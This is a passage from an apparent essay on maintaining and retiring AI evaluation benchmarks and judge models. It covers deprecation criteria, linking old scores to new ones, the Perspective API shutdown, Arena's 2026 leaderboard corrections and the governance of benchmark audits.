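When an alarm reveals a problem with a reference, evaluators often don't yet know how large the error is or how long it has lasted. Until they find out, they should postpone any decision that depends on the score, such as releasing a product or paying a supplier for meeting a target. LIBOR's users couldn't wait, because they needed an interest rate to carry out their contracts, but evaluators can pause most AI evaluations for a week.

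Stored outputs can help date the problem. Suppose a judge normally repeats 98% of its verdicts when it grades the same outputs again. The evaluators have today's judge regrade ten weeks of stored outputs, and it repeats 88% of the verdicts from the first six weeks and 98% of those from the last four. The judge probably changed around the end of the sixth week, so the last four weeks of scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones.

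After changing a reference, evaluators need to revisit only the decisions that the change could reverse. If it moved no system's score by more than six points, it could narrow the gap between two systems by at most 12, so a choice based on a 15-point lead still stands. If the lead was only three points, they need to regrade the two systems.

### Choosing a remedy

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding when to stop using a benchmark for current and future models. Full deprecation ends its use, while partial deprecation keeps the sound parts and corrects or removes the rest. The paper lists seven problems and suggests a usual remedy for five of them.

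| Problem | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Partial: remove leaked items or vary the details of questions |
| Statistical bias, such as too many items with the same answer | Partial: rebalance the items |
| High rate of wrong answers in the key | Partial if the errors are few and correctable, otherwise full for the affected part or the whole |
| Obsolete task | Full |
| Assumptions that no longer hold | Full |
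| Saturation, when systems approach the maximum score | None given |
| Change in the meaning of a task or label | None given |

The criteria deliberately have no numerical thresholds, which is sensible because the same fault can be harmless for one decision and serious for another. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which found errors in 6.49% of all questions and in 57% of the virology questions it examined. Like the answer key that was wrong on 5% of items, the whole test can still separate a weak system from a strong one, but it is a poor way to choose between two strong ones. Measuring a system's knowledge of virology would require a different test.

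Repairing a reference makes sense when its target still matters and evaluators can locate the fault, such as a bad prompt or a batch of wrong answers. If the target still matters but the reference can no longer measure it, evaluators need a replacement. A judge weaker than the systems it grades usually needs replacing, because rewriting its prompt won't give it the knowledge it lacks. Retiring a reference without a successor is right when the target no longer matters or when nothing available can measure it.

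San Joaquin and colleagues also want each deprecation to come with a report. The report should identify the affected version, the evidence, the timetable, any alternative and the person to contact, and explain how to interpret past results. Researchers and legal investigators should still be able to get permission to use the old benchmark.

They wrote two sample reports, with real faults but fictional dates and decisions. In one, users of the original SWE-bench have six months, until November 2025, to switch to SWE-bench Verified. In reality, OpenAI stopped recommending Verified a few months after that date, so a successor also needs an audit and a plan for retiring it. In the other, which covers a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite, users must exclude the faulty tasks from old results and reassess the models on the rest. Evaluators can do this without rerunning any model if they kept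 the result for each task, not just the total.

### Linking old scores to new ones

When evaluators replace a judge, they should run the old and new judges on the same outputs and publish both sets of scores.

| System | Old judge | New judge | Change | Old score minus 2 | Straight-line conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 66 | −6 | 70 | 67.3 |
| B | 65 | 64 | −1 | 63 | 62.3 |
| C | 50 | 51 | +1 | 48 | 51.4 |

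The average change is −2 points, but subtracting 2 from every old score makes A's score 4 points too high and C's 3 points too low. A fourth system, D, has only an old score, 69. Subtracting 2 gives D 67, which puts it ahead of A's new score of 66, although D scored three points below A under the old judge.

Chance is unlikely to explain the uneven changes if the samples are reasonably large. With 400 outputs and 44 changed verdicts per system, each change has a standard error of about 1.6 or 1.7 points. The changes for A and C differ by seven points, which is about three times the standard error of that difference. The old judge may have favored A's style, or the new judge may be biased against it. The evaluators can't tell which from the six scores alone, so they also need trusted labels for some of the outputs.

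Educational testers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An exam board writes new questions for each sitting, and a score of 600 in May should mean the same as 600 in October. The board can give both versions to the same pupils, or include some of the same questions in both. It then calculates a conversion, a process called equating. The linear method matches the average and the spread of the two sets of scores. In the example, the formula is:

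new score = 60.3 + 0.725 × (old score − 62.3)

The straight line fits better than subtracting 2, but it still puts A five points ahead of B, when the new judge scores A only two points higher. The choice of conversion can also change a decision. Suppose a company releases only systems that score at least 70 with the old judge, as A does. Subtracting 2 lowers the threshold to 68, so A fails with its new score of 66. The straight line lowers it to 65.9, so A passes. It would be better to have experts label outputs from systems near the threshold and use those labels to set a new one.

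Equating works when both versions of a test measure the same thing about equally reliably, and when the same conversion holds for every group of pupils. The judges in the example don't meet the last condition. Exam boards also typically estimate their conversions from hundreds or thousands of pupils, not three. Essay marking is a closer parallel, because the markers change as well as the questions. Testing programs can use trend scoring, in which this year's markers regrade a sample of last year's scripts.

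For AI, the equivalent is to have the new judge regrade the stored outputs of every system that will appear in the new ranking. This is usually cheap, and it removes the need for a conversion. If the outputs are lost but the old system is still available, evaluators can run it again. If neither is available, the system's score should stay in the old series.

They should also mark the break wherever they plot the scores. Suppose a chart tracks the best score so far. System A holds it with 72 from the old judge, and then a new system scores 68 with the new judge. If the chart joins the two series, it shows a fall of four points. But A scores 66 when the new judge regrades it, so the best score has risen by two points.

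### A judge that changed under a leaderboard

Stanford's HELM leaderboard graded text from 37 language models with Perspective API, a free Google service that rates how toxic a piece of text is. Google retrained Perspective from time to time, often without an announcement, but HELM kept the scores it had recorded when it added each model instead of regrading the text. When the leaderboard was about six months old, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) regraded all the stored text with the then-current version of Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

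On HELM's main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed, which led to 24 changes in rank. The share of toxic outputs from OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, moving it from 35th place to 23rd. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because other models' scores improved. The most recently added models kept their scores because an up-to-date version of the grader had scored them. The old ranking therefore partly reflected when each model was added.

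Regrading only part of the data causes a different error. In this kind of test, a model continues a prompt, and researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. The prompts came from a public collection in which Perspective had originally rated 21,744 as toxic. In 2023, it rated only 11,676 as toxic. Researchers who regraded the continuations but kept the old prompt labels therefore had many milder prompts in the toxic group. This made the models look less toxic than they did when the same version of Perspective graded both prompts and continuations.

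Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard regrade a fixed control set whenever it adds a model. If the results change, it should regrade every earlier model, and either label or remove those it can't regrade. But a leaderboard might go months without adding a model, so it also needs to regrade the control set on a regular schedule.

### When the provider withdraws the judge

Researchers can regrade with the old judge only while it is still available. Google will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. After it closes, nobody will be able to verify those papers' scores or grade a new model on the same scale.

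To limit the damage from Perspective's shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare Perspective with a successor by scoring the same texts with the new tool. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which protects the people who wrote them. Users must get the texts from the original datasets, and some may have disappeared. The archive also can't show how Perspective would have scored text that a future model writes, so its creators want people to use it only for historical comparison.

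Leaderboards that used OpenAI's models as judges have the same problem. AlpacaEval compares each system's answers with those of a baseline model. Its *Leaderboard* names a GPT-4 preview from November 2023 as both the baseline and the judge for version 2.0. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists that model twice, with shutdown dates of March 26 and October 23, 2026. Whichever date applies, the published scores remain after the shutdown, but nobody can use OpenAI's public service to add a system under the same judge. When AlpacaEval introduced its second version, it kept the first available through a software setting, which is good practice but can't bring back a model that its provider has shut down.

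Losing the baseline does less harm, as long as the evaluators kept its answers. The Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark compared systems with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI also shut down in March 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* preserves the judge's verdicts on 72 systems for all 500 questions. Researchers can still use these verdicts to study the old ranking or, if they also have the systems' answers, to test whether a new judge agrees with the old one.

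OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. It may retire models labeled "preview" with as little as two weeks' notice, so they are a poor choice for a judge. The version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. At that rate, a benchmark intended to last five years could need three or four judges.

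OpenAI recommends replacing that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be a simple upgrade for a company that uses the model to summarize documents, but an evaluator has to treat the replacement as a new instrument and collect a new set of parallel scores. Evaluators can also lose their records. OpenAI scheduled its platform for running evaluations to close on November 30, 2026, so users had to export their work before then.

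A judge model with downloadable weights is safer because evaluators can keep a copy. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using such models for new projects and clearly recording the version. A saved copy protects against withdrawal and silent changes, but it will still fall behind the systems it grades. Evaluators should therefore plan from the start for a period when the old and new judges both run, and schedule it well before any shutdown date.

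### What Arena changed in 2026

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, made several corrections in 2026 that show how to repair a leaderboard while it is in use. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in May to count votes from a new kind of comparison, which interrupts an ordinary chat with one model to show answers from two. These votes favored the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical model behind its rankings, which let it correct the rankings without discarding the votes.

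In September, it changed how it measures whether AI agents follow a user's directions. The old score measured only how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes eight, while another makes two and fixes one. The old method gives them 80% and 50%, although the second model needed far fewer corrections. The new method grades every turn it can judge.

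In October, Arena replaced a measure of how quickly agents recover from failed computer commands. An AI judge, rather than simple rules, now identifies the failures, and the score is the number of failures per command. Arena explained why and renamed the measure, so the change is hard to miss. The September measure kept its old name, so someone comparing its August and October scores could easily overlook the change.

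Arena promised to recalculate older results for both measures with the new method and publish them, which is the right remedy. But in October it changed the judge and the formula together, so the recalculated scores alone won't show how much each change affected the results. Applying the old formula to the new judge's verdicts would separate the two effects.

EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, uses a simpler method. It keeps earlier versions of its leaderboards on separate pages marked "Legacy". This prevents people from confusing the old and new scales, but they still can't tell how an old system would score on the new one.

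### Who should decide

The organization that decides whether a reference is still sound often has an interest in the answer. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, audited it, announced that it was no longer useful and recommended a replacement, while its own models competed on both. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark their models do well on. A benchmark's creators may also want to protect their reputations.

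There is a good case for letting developers do audits anyway, because they have the access, money and skilled staff. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 task reviews by engineers, which few universities could have afforded.

But a developer has the most reason to look for errors that lower its score, and OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that its model had often failed. To keep the benefits of the developer's access and money, outsiders could choose the items, including a random sample of tasks the model passed, and make the final decision, while the developer supplies the computing power and pays the reviewers.

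San Joaquin and colleagues would let a benchmark's creators act first, and let a government agency or industry panel step in if the creators refuse or can't be reached. Anyone affected could appeal to independent experts within a fixed time. In one of their scenarios, a safety institute urgently retires a test of chemical knowledge, its creators appeal, and the institute accepts a corrected version. They suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The stakes are higher in the EU because its AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

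A more ambitious proposal would stop developers from running the tests themselves. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare AI evaluation with university entrance exams. In their design, PeerBench, models answer secret questions in a sealed environment, and the organizers replace a fixed share of the questions every round. Reviewers from many organizations write and check the questions, and lose standing if their work is poor. They publish a digital fingerprint of each test in advance, so others can later verify that nobody altered it.

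The questions that carry over from one round to the next could link the scores, as shared questions do between versions of an exam. But outsiders can't check a secret question until the organizers retire it. Wohnig and colleagues have built only a prototype and present it as an addition to open benchmarks. It isn't yet clear whether enough qualified people would keep writing questions for it.

Existing institutions offer a more practical model. Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for collecting difficult test questions, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, whereas Google is closing Perspective without a comparable handover. Hartmann and colleagues want research associations to set up a permanent body that could take over instruments in this way. They acknowledge that nobody has found a lasting way to fund it, because research grants usually end long before the instruments stop needing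 maintenance.

Formal independence may not be enough. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that since about the 1980s, small groups of private firms have written technical standards faster than traditional bodies by consulting fewer people. They argue that making AI evaluations more like standards would not fix the evaluations' problems, and might give companies' own tests unearned authority. Affected people and experts in the relevant harms should first agree on what a system must achieve, and evaluators should then design tests for it.

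Another objection is that formal standards could lock in measures that aren't ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI systems "is in its infancy" and called for funding to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs see this as a way to delay regulation and keep industry experts in charge. The concern about immature tests is still reasonable, but avoiding formal standards doesn't prevent lock-in. Perspective became the usual measure of toxicity without any formal standard, and researchers kept using it after its biases were well known.

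It would be safer to standardize how organizations run a benchmark before standardizing what it measures, because rules about version numbers, notice periods, conflicts of interest and regrading would work equally well if a better test replaced the current one next year. The IOSCO Principles take much the same approach to financial benchmarks.

| Duty | Administrator of a critical financial benchmark | AI evaluation in 2026 |
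|---|---|---|
| Check that it still measures its target | Every two years by law, and when a supervised bank announces it will leave | Voluntary guidance |
| Plan for its end | Written plan under the IOSCO Principles | Recommended by San Joaquin and colleagues |
| Give notice | Almost ten months for the first LIBOR rates to end | Six months for most OpenAI models, but possibly two weeks for previews |
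| Link old results to new ones | Fixed margins in LIBOR's fallbacks | Arena's promised recalculations |
| Keep the old version running if users need it | The regulator compelled publication of synthetic LIBOR | The provider decides |

Arena's corrections, OpenAI's notice periods and NIST's draft guidance are all voluntary. The full set of financial rules would be excessive for a university team that maintains a free benchmark, since no contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depend on its scores. The case for binding duties is stronger when a regulator uses a score to decide which rules apply to a model, because the company being graded may also have built the test or supplied the judge.
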